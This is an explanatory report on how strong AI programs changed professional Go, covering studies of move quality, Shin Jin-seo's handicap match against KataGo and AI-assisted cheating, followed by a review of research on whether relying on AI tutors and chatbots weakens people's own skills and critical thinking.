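Shin and colleagues used KataGo to score almost 5.9 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021, simulating 10,000 continuations for each. The quality of the moves hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee and strong programs became available.

The flat line before 2016 is surprising, because players in those 66 years thought that Go theory was advancing. Some of that progress may have been in directions that KataGo doesn't rate highly. Some may also have come after the first 60 moves, which are all the study covers. Earlier research had suggested that players learned most from AI in those moves, but they make up little more than a quarter of a game between Korean professionals, which lasts 216 moves on average.

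To measure originality, the researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence new to their database, which they called the novel move. Novel moves had been coming later and later in the game, because more recorded games leave fewer unplayed sequences. After 2016 they suddenly came earlier. They also became much better, according to the study's regression. The table gives its results in percentage points of win rate, compared with an ordinary move before strong AI.

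| Type of move | Before strong AI | After strong AI | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| Novel move | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |

Before AlphaGo, a player who left the known opening sequences lost about 0.61 points on average. Afterwards, the average loss fell to about 0.09 points, so novel opening moves are now only slightly worse than ordinary ones.

An improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to 18 points over the first 60 moves, because each player makes 30 of them. If a typical professional could play their pre-AlphaGo self, KataGo would therefore estimate the later version's chance of winning at roughly 68 per cent by move 60.

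This is good evidence against one version of Lee's worry, because players chose these moves without a program to consult, so they must have learned something from their study and remembered it.

### Understanding or memory?

They may have kept only a set of memorised answers. Shin and colleagues took this possibility seriously and tested it in several ways:

- They removed the 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves still improved after 2016.
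- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had left every known sequence, so players could no longer be repeating a memorised game. Quality still rose in moves 21 to 50.
- They looked only at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line. These replies improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games that a program had played against itself, as if these had existed before AlphaGo. If players had merely been copying AI games, many of their novel moves would have stopped counting as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

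These tests make it very unlikely that players are just reciting whole games, but they are weaker evidence against players memorising individual moves or short sequences. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, which a player could have memorised just as easily. A position can also be new as a whole even though one corner follows a sequence that every professional knows. The replies to departures are the best evidence of understanding, although players study common departures too.

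PAGE's results suggest that imitating AI matters most early in the game. After 2016, professionals' agreement with AI rose sharply in the first 50 moves and much more slowly in later moves. Players evidently find it easier to learn AI's openings than its middle-game judgement.

### Are professionals all starting to play alike?

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) summarised earlier research which found that exposure to AI has led to more novelty in board games, but also to convergence on fewer patterns. Both can happen if every player abandons the old openings for the same new ones, since their games will look original compared with those of 1990 but rather similar to one another. Professional openings changed very fast after AlphaGo and then settled down.

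In their own study, Cerioli and colleagues instead measure how much the fights on a board depend on one another, which they call strategic tension. A player can settle each area before moving on, or leave several groups unsettled at once so that a single move affects them all.

To measure it, they treat a position as a network. Its nodes are groups of stones and areas that neither side controls yet. Two nodes have a strong link if they are close together and adding a stone at a random point tends to change KataGo's forecast for both. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths, which grows as more nodes affect one another. If every link has a strength of 1, two linked groups have a tension of 1, three groups in a chain have about 1.41, and three groups that all affect each other have 2.

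The researchers applied this measure to professional games from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension stayed fairly level until 2007, started rising after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. Professionals are now close to the program Leela Zero on this measure. General improvement can't easily explain the change, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Beginners create a lot of it by accident in messy, close-range fights.

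Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the rise to early programs that used Monte Carlo tree search. This seems doubtful, because professionals had little reason to copy the style of programs much weaker than they were. In August 2008, a program running on a supercomputer needed nine handicap stones to beat a professional. Something else probably started the trend, perhaps a new generation of aggressive players, and AlphaGo then accelerated it.

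The new style also has a drawback. Professionals have learned to enter complicated positions like those AI programs tend to choose, but they still aren't as good at resolving them. In balanced positions, their error rate climbs steadily through the late middle game as unresolved fights pile up, while the programs' error rate seems to stay low.

### Did AI widen the gap between players?

Lee said in July that AI had widened the gap between professionals because top players make the best use of it. This is plausible. Everyone can now learn from the same free AI programs, so differences in how well people learn could matter more.

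The best direct evidence suggests that AI narrowed the skill gap among professionals. Sukwoong Choi, Hyo Kang, Namil Kim and Junsik Kim compared about 750,000 professional moves from before and after the first strong program became available to the public. Players made fewer and smaller mistakes afterward, and they improved most early in the game, when the result is most uncertain. Professionals at every level gained, but the less skilled gained more. Young players also gained more than older ones, which widened the gap between generations.

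Lee could still be right about later years, because that study covers only the first few, when weaker players could quickly remove their most obvious opening mistakes. Once everyone has done that, games depend more on the middle game, which nobody can memorise. AI could therefore have made professionals more equal in the opening and less equal later in the game. That would fit PAGE's finding on where players imitate AI, but it is only a hypothesis.

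Shin Jin-seo's record is consistent with Lee's view, but it would look similar if Shin were simply better at Go. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo* says that he has ranked first on the Go Ratings website since 2019. Live in the Future cites a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League in which he played KataGo's recommended move 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 28.5 per cent for the average professional. A very strong player finds good moves with or without AI, and many of those will match KataGo's.

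Shin's rating doesn't settle the question either. Live in the Future puts it at 3,697, against about 3,540 for Lee in 2016, and attributes the whole difference to AI. A player with a 157-point lead would win about 71 per cent of games. But ratings measure results against opponents of the same era, so if AI made every professional equally stronger, nobody's rating would change. The gap suggests that Shin dominates his rivals more than Lee did in 2016, when Lee was 33 and no longer ranked first.

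Go also had dominant champions, such as Lee Chang-ho, long before it had strong programs. And Shin can be beaten, since Star News Korea (2026) reports that Wang Xinghao, then ranked only fourth in China, beat him in the semi-finals of the LG Cup, a major world tournament, and won the tournament in June.

Lee calls the difference between himself and Shin "heaven and earth" and says he would now need handicap stones to play him. Lee is 43 and retired seven years ago, so that comparison is weak evidence about active players. A better test would be whether higher-rated professionals win a larger share of their games now than they did before 2016, as they should if AI helps the best players most. Until someone runs that test, Lee's claim is an informed opinion about the very top of the game, and the evidence for professionals as a whole is against it.

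### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The day after Seoul newspapers reported Lee's remarks, Shin began a three-game match against KataGo in the city. The sponsors were a publisher of mathematics textbooks and the Korea Economic Daily. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course about the games, says that the organisers chose the conditions to give both sides a roughly equal chance. They gave Shin three advantages:

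- He placed two handicap stones before KataGo's first move.
- He had five hours per game, followed by overtime of 30 seconds a move. KataGo had to answer within 20 seconds.
- KataGo had to stop calculating while he was thinking.

The two-stone handicap was worth about 19 points to Black. White's usual compensation under Korean rules is 6.5 points, so having the next move in an even position is worth roughly that much. An extra move is worth about twice as much, or 13 points, because it turns a position where the opponent is about to play into one where you are. With two stones, Black has both the first move and an extra one, which comes to 19.5 points, less the half point White still got to prevent ties. Published estimates are close, ranging from 17 points in 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) to 18.5 in Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

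ETNews described KataGo as running at the highest specification available. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* lists the hardware as four RTX 3090 graphics cards with 96 gigabytes of memory in total. The DoNews brief is machine-written and not a strong source, but if it is right, ETNews's description is wrong, because the RTX 3090 is a gaming card released in 2020 and much faster cards existed by 2026.

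| Game | Date | Winner | Margin | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo | Resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin had hoped to win all three games. Segye Ilbo reported that he started a fight early in the first, met an unexpected reply and lost badly, resigning after 245 moves. He said afterwards that even one win would now be difficult. KataGo rates Black's chances at about 99 per cent at the start of a two-stone game, but that figure assumes Black will play as well as KataGo. Human professionals had done very poorly with two stones before this match, according to the daily Chosun Ilbo, which Guancha cites.

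Shin spent over a month preparing a plan for the second game, according to 정 (2026) in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*. He chose the "flying knife", a long and complicated corner sequence that became popular in the AI era. It fills a large part of the board with settled stones, which leaves the stronger player less room to catch up. KataGo attacked fiercely in the middle game, and Shin thought at one point that he was going to lose. But DoNews reports that KataGo's estimate of his chances never fell below 89 per cent. He won by 4.5 points.

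That game lasted 290 moves and about 4 hours 50 minutes, according to 천 (2026) in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (羊城晚报 counts 299 moves). KataGo played 145 moves at up to 20 seconds each, so it used at most 48 minutes. That left at least four hours for Shin, or about 100 seconds a move.

KataGo changed its opening for the deciding game, but Shin again avoided fighting and took secure territory. He attacked at move 80, then built a large area from the top of the board into the centre and turned it into points. After that, he counted the score repeatedly and played safe to the end.

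羊城晚报 gives two reasons why avoiding fights made sense. When KataGo starts a fight or leaves one of its own weak groups alone, a human opponent has to assume it has already calculated the continuation. Each fight also gives the stronger side another chance to win back the 18 or so points. Weaker players with a large lead have always tried to simplify the game. But modern professionals tend to keep several fights open at once, so Shin had to go against recent habits to simplify.

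He said after the match that he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI, according to 이데일리. Live in the Future quotes him as saying that copying AI's moves had led to heavy fighting and easy losses, and concludes that he won by being as unlike a machine as possible. That conclusion goes too far, because nobody seems to have published how often his moves in these games matched KataGo's, and his favourite opening came from years of study with AI. It seems more likely that he used what he had learned from KataGo but chose the plan himself, which is close to the partnership Lee recommends.

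### What the match showed

Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and he had a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. PC Gamer's September headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, left out the handicap, as did ETNews's headline, although ETNews mentioned it in a photo caption. PC Gamer's headline also called it a "3-hour match", though the second game alone took nearly five hours, and the article called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine had beaten it without a handicap three years earlier, though not in an official match and only by exploiting a blind spot.

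Live in the Future quotes him as saying, "It is impossible to beat AI on even terms at this point." Before AlphaGo, the best programs needed a handicap of four or five stones against top professionals, whereas the best professional now needs two stones against a program.

Live in the Future estimates the remaining gap by subtracting Shin's winning margins from the value of his stones, which gives about 13.5 points for the second game and 7 for the third. These estimates are unreliable because a player who is safely ahead gives up points to avoid risk. Shin's time advantage also distorts them by making the gap look smaller, and three games are too few to show a trend.

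The match is also weak evidence that humans have improved, because Lee played HanDol twice with a two-stone handicap in 2019 and won once. KataGo in 2026 was probably much stronger than HanDol, which makes Shin's two wins more impressive, but the time limits and hardware were different. The studies of millions of moves are much better evidence. Shin's match gives a rough idea of how far ahead the programs still are.

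Shin wants a harder handicap next time, and the publisher's chief executive plans to repeat the event in 2027. Removing a stone would take away about 13 points, which might make the match one-sided. The organisers could instead start Shin on an empty board with a lead of, say, 12 points and reduce that lead each year. That would show much more precisely whether people are catching up.

### Cheating, teaching and money

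A phone can now run a program that beats the world champion, which makes cheating easy and very effective. In 2020 the Korea Baduk Association suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year after she admitted using AI in an online game. China's Go association banned a professional for eight years for consulting a program on a phone during the national championships in December 2024.

Investigators can look for moves that are too good or too strange. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) analyses a game that a professional lost to an opponent suspected of cheating. The suspect played several moves that few humans would consider, and all of the suspect's moves from 39 to 51 matched KataGo's first recommendation. Up to move 61, the suspect lost an average of only 0.16 points per move. Once the suspect's win rate reached 98 per cent, their moves began to lose more points, much as AlphaGo's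 did when it was ahead.

As honest players learn to play like KataGo, resemblance to AI becomes weaker evidence of cheating, so organisers have to rely more on searching players, banning phones and delaying broadcasts. In December 2022 the Chinese professional Yang Dingxin publicly accused a compatriot, Li Xuanhao, of cheating, partly because Li's play resembled AI so closely. The Chinese association found no evidence of cheating and suspended Yang for six months.

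There is much less evidence about teaching. Strong teachers used to be concentrated in Korea, China and Japan, but a student anywhere can now get better analysis for free. This probably helps isolated players most. It also changes the teacher's job from knowing the best move to explaining it. No good study seems to have compared students who learn mainly from a program with those who learn mainly from people.

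Broadcasts now show spectators an AI program's estimate of each player's chance of winning, so even a beginner can see at once who is ahead. But the display also reveals every mistake by the champions and leaves viewers and commentators less to argue about. It is unclear whether AI has increased or reduced the audience, since many other things affect it, including competition from video games.

The best players, at least, still earn a lot. Asiae's *Shin Jin-seo Wins Ing Cup at Go Olympics* reports that in 2023 Shin's prize money passed 1 billion won (roughly $750,000) for the fourth year in a row. Wang won 300 million won for his LG Cup victory in June 2026, and Shin received 250 million won and a Genesis G90 car for the KataGo match. A three-game exhibition against a program can pay almost as much as winning a major tournament against people. But sponsors will pay the world's top player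 to compete in almost any format, so his income is a poor guide to how the hundreds of lower-ranked professionals are doing.

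## Does relying on AI weaken people's own thinking?

Professional Go players got better after they began studying with AI, but they knew they would have to play without it, so they had a strong reason to understand what it taught them. Most people can keep a chatbot open while they work, so they could get good results for years without finding out whether they can still do the job alone.

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing a mental task to a tool. Writing a shopping list is an everyday, uncontroversial example. Offloading can lead to deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. A student who offloads too early may never acquire the skill.

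AI can improve people's work while they use it, leave them worse at doing the work alone, and make them less willing to question its answers. Any of these effects can occur without the others. Plenty of evidence shows that AI improves people's work. The evidence about unaided skill is growing fast but contradictory, and few experiments have measured whether people still question AI's answers.

### Practising with AI, then taking a test alone

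The best-known experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the journal PNAS published in 2025, compared three ways of practising mathematics. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions. Some practised without AI, some with an ordinary version of ChatGPT, and some with a version that gave hints but held back the answer. All of them then took a test without AI. KQED gives the results relative to the students who had no AI:

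| Practice with | Practice problems solved | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| ChatGPT with safeguards | 127% more | About the same |

The safeguards removed the harm but didn't produce any extra learning. Students who solved more than twice as many practice problems did no better on the test, so success with the tool was a poor guide to what they had learned. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, even the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

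The ordinary chatbot often got these problems wrong, so bad explanations might account for some of the damage. The more recent *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) rules that out for its own results, because the researchers gave the AI the correct solutions in advance. The paper reports three short online experiments on fractions and reading comprehension, with 1,222 American adults in total. In the largest, only some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they solved 11 fraction problems. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems.

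People who had used the AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent in the control group. In an earlier version of the experiment the gap was much larger, at 57 against 74 per cent, and the AI group also skipped nearly twice as many problems. But Grace Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier version was flawed, because the AI had helped some weak participants pass a check meant to exclude people who couldn't solve basic fractions. The smaller gap is therefore the better estimate. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

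How people used the AI seems to matter as well:

| Group | Share of AI group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 61% | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Had AI but didn't use it | 12% | 89% |
| Control group, no AI available | – | 77% |

The people who ignored the AI did much better than the control group, although neither group had any help from it, so they must have differed in some other way, perhaps in confidence or determination. The people who asked for hints might have differed too, so the results don't show that asking for hints is safe and asking for answers isn't. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles in which participants who requested AI help did worse once it was gone.

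### Experiments in which AI helped people learn

Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it under supervision, with or without an ordinary chatbot. Those with the chatbot scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to around the 60th percentile. The gain was still there a week later. The quality of their unaided essays hardly changed.

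In December 2025, Fischer, Rau and Rilke reported a result that is even harder to reconcile with the Turkish one. They gave 334 university students a textbook to prepare for an exam with money at stake, and gave some of them an AI tutor as well. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD. Students who could use it from the start scored 0.21 SD higher than those who first had to read on their own, the kind of restriction many teachers would recommend.

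The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. In the fraction and school mathematics experiments, students were practising a procedure, and a chatbot that gives the answer removes the practice. In the other two, they were trying to understand new material, and a clear explanation helps with that even if getting it takes no effort. The exam in the study by Fischer and colleagues also gave students a reason to learn, whereas Grace Liu and colleagues told participants that wrong answers wouldn't affect their pay. People who expect to need a skill will probably use AI differently from people who only want to finish the task.

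### Essays and brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, did more than any other study to spread the worry. They divided 54 people into three equal groups, which wrote short essays over three sessions using ChatGPT, a search engine, or no tool, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups.

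These results mostly describe what happens while people use the tool, and they aren't very surprising, since it is hard to quote a sentence you didn't compose. The evidence of a lasting effect, which Kosmyna and colleagues call "cognitive debt", comes from a fourth session with only 18 participants. In that session, the ChatGPT users wrote without help, and some of those who had used no tool switched to ChatGPT.

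Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the study, calculate that it would have needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Some of the study's comparisons of essay topics rest on two to four essays per group. They also find that its results and discussion sections contradict each other on the direction of one fourth-session outcome. Weaker connectivity can also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation, so it doesn't necessarily mean less thinking.

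One of their points, especially relevant to Lee's warning, is that if handing over more of the work always caused more cognitive debt, the search engine group should have remembered less than the group with no tool. The two groups did equally well. The MIT study is reasonable evidence that people engage less with an essay when ChatGPT writes much of it, but very weak evidence that their ability to write declines.

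### Doctors who lost their AI assistant

Students are still learning, so experiments on them can't show whether AI erodes a skill that someone already has. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

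Four centres in Poland introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* describes the 19 doctors as experienced, with more than 2,000 procedures each. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent afterwards (145 of 648). HMP Global Learning Network puts the plausible range for the fall at 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

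If AI caused the whole difference, doctors used to it would miss adenomas in about 60 of every 1,000 patients they examined without it. Marcin Romańczyk, who helped run the study, told Rogelberg (2025) of Fortune that the result surprised him, and suggested that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. They may have been waiting for it to highlight something instead of searching the whole image.

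But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so tired or hurried doctors could explain part of the drop. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a lower rate than without it in the first period. Perhaps their own skill fell by more than the AI could make up for, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 procedures, although habits of attention can change much faster than knowledge.

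Hospitals should take this warning seriously, but a single study of 19 doctors can't establish how common the problem is. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then tested all of them without it, would give a much clearer answer.

### Do people still question the answers?

Lee told his audiences that people should judge AI's answers independently, which requires them to notice when an answer might be wrong. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used AI in office work and similar jobs, and collected 936 examples of tasks. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Participants' effort also shifted from producing work to checking and combining what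 the AI produced.

The survey's obvious weakness is that it asked people how much they had thought instead of measuring it. It also can't distinguish carelessness from a sensible decision to check less because the AI is usually right about an easy task.

A better test is to give people a task that the AI gets wrong. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues did this with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked about 25 per cent faster and produced clearly better work. On a business problem chosen so that GPT-4 would mislead them, 84 per cent of consultants without AI reached the right answer, but only 60 to 70 per cent of those with it did. Many of these well-paid professionals accepted a wrong answer to a problem that most could solve alone. AI models have improved greatly since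 then and make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones are probably harder to spot, and people have less practice at looking for them.

Experience with AI doesn't seem to fix this. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), which surveyed 299 students in science and technology subjects, found that neither older students nor those with more experience of AI were automatically more reflective about using it. It proposes a possible "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who delegate work get worse at it and so have to delegate more. Testing this would require following the same students over time.

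Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) acknowledges that general-purpose chatbots without teaching safeguards can harm critical thinking. Microsoft also sells AI to schools, so it has little reason to exaggerate that risk.

### The AI tutor trials of 2026

Companies have built AI tutors that are supposed to avoid these problems, and three trials published in 2026 had very different results. A fourth, which appeared in November, helps explain why.

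| Place | Students | How they used AI | Amount of use | Effect on scores or grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 in junior secondary school | In pairs, in lessons their teachers had planned | 69% reached 12 hours in eight weeks of lessons | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | Below-grade-level pupils in 18 middle schools | One click away during practice sessions | Typical pupil used it on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 SD per year |
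| Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates | Optional assistant on the course website | About 15% ever used it | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |
| 19 universities | 7,200 undergraduates and postgraduates | Tools their own instructors had designed | Uneven | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |

In Sierra Leone, Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that leads pupils through problems with questions. Researchers randomly chose 24 of 48 mathematics classrooms to use it in half their lessons. Teachers set each lesson's goal, wrote questions to start pupils off, and led a discussion afterwards. Pupils gained the equivalent of 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, a figure that is large partly because pupils there usually learn little in a year. In an Arizona study of a different AI tutor, researchers equated 0.11 standard deviations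 with three months of learning. By that conversion, the Sierra Leone gain would be about seven months.

Google ran the trial of its own product, but it registered the analysis in advance and paid an outside company to set and score the tests. The bigger uncertainty is how much of the gain came from Gemini, since the lessons that used it also brought computers or tablets and paired work. Stronger pupils gained more. Google estimates that a pupil who started one standard deviation (SD) above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below gained only about 0.06 SD.

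Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed pupils in Tennessee for two school years. The pupils used Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, together with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which withholds answers and asks guiding questions. Their gains were small, about the same as other studies have found for Khan Academy without AI. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 per cent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but pupils didn't use it detectably more.

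The Maryland trial looks the most alarming. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned university instructors to offer an AI assistant on their course websites in autumn 2025, and reported the results in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations (SD) when sections of the same course were compared, and by 0.29 SD across all courses, though the second result was not statistically significant at the usual level. Students' recorded participation in online course activities fell much more, by 0.90 SD.

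Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, gives good reasons to doubt that the assistant caused this. Only about 15 per cent of the students with access used it, and 40 per cent of those had just one session. If the whole effect came through the 15 per cent who used it, and the same share used it in the matched courses, each of them would have lost about 2.5 SD (0.37 divided by 0.15). A drop that large would make an average student one of the worst in the class, which isn't credible after a few questions to a chatbot. With only 30 instructors, chance differences in how they graded or used the course website seem a more likely explanation. Bartanen also points out that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutor mode, which guides students towards an answer. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI harms learning,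 and it provides almost no evidence about AI tutoring.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which instructors decided how to use AI. Some built simulated clients for students to interview, and others built coaches that asked questions or tools that produced endless practice problems. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start immediately or a term later, and measured learning mostly with supervised exams on paper. Scores rose by 0.26 SD when they compared classes and 0.32 SD when they compared students. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who had found the harm in Turkey, also co-wrote this paper, which had a much more positive result.

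### What made the difference?

Withholding answers isn't enough to make an AI tutor work. Khanmigo withheld them, and most pupils ignored it. Withholding them isn't always necessary either, since students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment learned more with ordinary chatbots. It can also be hard to get an AI to do it. An instructor who had changed the prompt several times told Li and colleagues that the AI still gave away the answers to discussion questions.

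An AI tutor can't teach students who never use it, but more use helps only if students think while they use it. Students in Turkey used ordinary ChatGPT a lot and learned less.

The most plausible explanation is that a teacher who plans the activity can get students both to use the AI and to do the thinking. This fits the results from Sierra Leone and the 19 universities well. Two trials in American elementary schools suggest that supervision alone achieves little. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports that adults who encouraged children to use an AI reading tutor, but did not teach them, raised its use by one to four minutes a week, from a very low level, and the children read no better.

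No trial has tested this explanation directly. The four trials in the table differ in country, age, subject and software, and Li and colleagues say their own was too small to show which designs worked best. Teachers can also offload too much to AI. FutureEd describes a randomised trial, led by Sungu, in which students felt less motivated to learn when their teachers had an AI assistant for planning and feedback. Students of the weaker teachers also scored lower on their final exams.

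### LearnLM and Hassabis's advice

Google built Guided Learning on its research for LearnLM, the education model it presented in Seoul, so the Sierra Leone trial tests that approach fairly directly. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) writes for Google that Guided Learning leaves the "cognitive heavy lifting" to the student. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 per cent of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2 per cent. Requests for solutions fell from 25 per cent of pupils' questions in the first week to 10 per cent in the last.

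(The technical report puts conversations that focused on direct answers at only 5 per cent of the total. An average can't be lower than every figure it comes from, so unless the share dipped in the middle of the trial, the two documents must be counting different things.)

These numbers show that LearnLM behaves as Google designed it to, at least when teachers are in the room, and the test scores show that pupils learned mathematics. Google didn't measure whether the pupils became better at thinking for themselves in general, or more willing to challenge an AI. Outside the classroom, pupils can also choose an ordinary chatbot that answers at once, and then they lose the protection of a tutor that asks questions.

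Hassabis has advised young people to study science and mathematics while trying out AI tools. This is sensible because people with a solid grounding are better at recognising a bad answer, and Lee has made a similar point about students who haven't yet built that foundation. But a student who follows this advice by having AI do their mathematics homework may learn very little.

### Is AI like a calculator?

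People who think the worry is exaggerated often compare AI with calculators, which teachers once feared would ruin children's arithmetic. *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), a study in which 94 programmers mentioned overreliance on AI as a concern, includes the comparison in passing. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that most students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons kept or improved their skills with pencil and paper. The exception was the fourth grade, around age nine, where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. The history is therefore less reassuring than people usually assume, because calculators did some harm when they arrived while children were still learning arithmetic.

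AI also differs from a calculator in ways that make offloading thinking to it riskier. A calculator is almost always right, so its user rarely needs to check the arithmetic. It does only one narrow step, so the user still has to decide what to calculate and whether the result makes sense. A chatbot can make those decisions too, and it sometimes gets them wrong in fluent, confident prose.

Losing a skill isn't always bad. Most people can't navigate by the stars and never need to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doctor finds adenomas in 28 of every 100 patients. With AI the doctor finds them in 34, but comes to rely on it so much that without it the doctor finds them in only 22. If the AI is available for more than half of the patients, the doctor finds more adenomas overall than before. If it is available for nearly all of them, the lost skill hardly matters except when the system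 breaks down.

Losing a skill matters more when a failure would be both sudden and serious. Pilots rarely need to fly by hand, but when the automation fails they may have seconds to do it well, which is why the US aviation regulator urged airlines in 2013 to give pilots more practice at manual flying. It also matters when people need the skill to judge the tool's work, as an editor needs to be able to write. Students may also need one skill to learn a harder one. Someone who can't manipulate fractions will struggle with algebra, even if they never need fractions at work.

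None of this covers the loss that Lee felt most. He could have gone on playing Go with his skill intact.

### Effects over years

Most of the randomized experiments were very short. Grace Liu and colleagues measured the effect of 10 to 15 minutes with AI, and Contractor and Reyes tested people a week later. The Tennessee trial lasted two school years, but its pupils barely used the AI. So nobody has good experimental evidence on what happens to people who rely heavily on AI for years, which is what Lee was worried about.

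Longer-term studies exist, but they can't prove that AI use caused the changes they found. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3.2 million exercises that students did on tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that a chatbot could solve for them, and later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers on the website Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users who had reached elite contests, where AI is banned.

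The difference between the two groups of programmers resembles what happened in Go. People who know they will have to perform without AI seem able to practise with it and keep improving. Alternatively, the people who reach elite contests may be talented enough to improve with any tools.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this gap in the evidence persists. AI companies can see how millions of people use their products but not what those people can do without them, and researchers can test unaided skill only in small groups. A long trial would also need a comparison group that avoided AI for years, which few students or office workers would now agree to do. Regular tests without AI would be more practical. Universities already hold supervised exams, and a hospital could have its doctors do some colonoscopies unaided and track how many adenomas they find.
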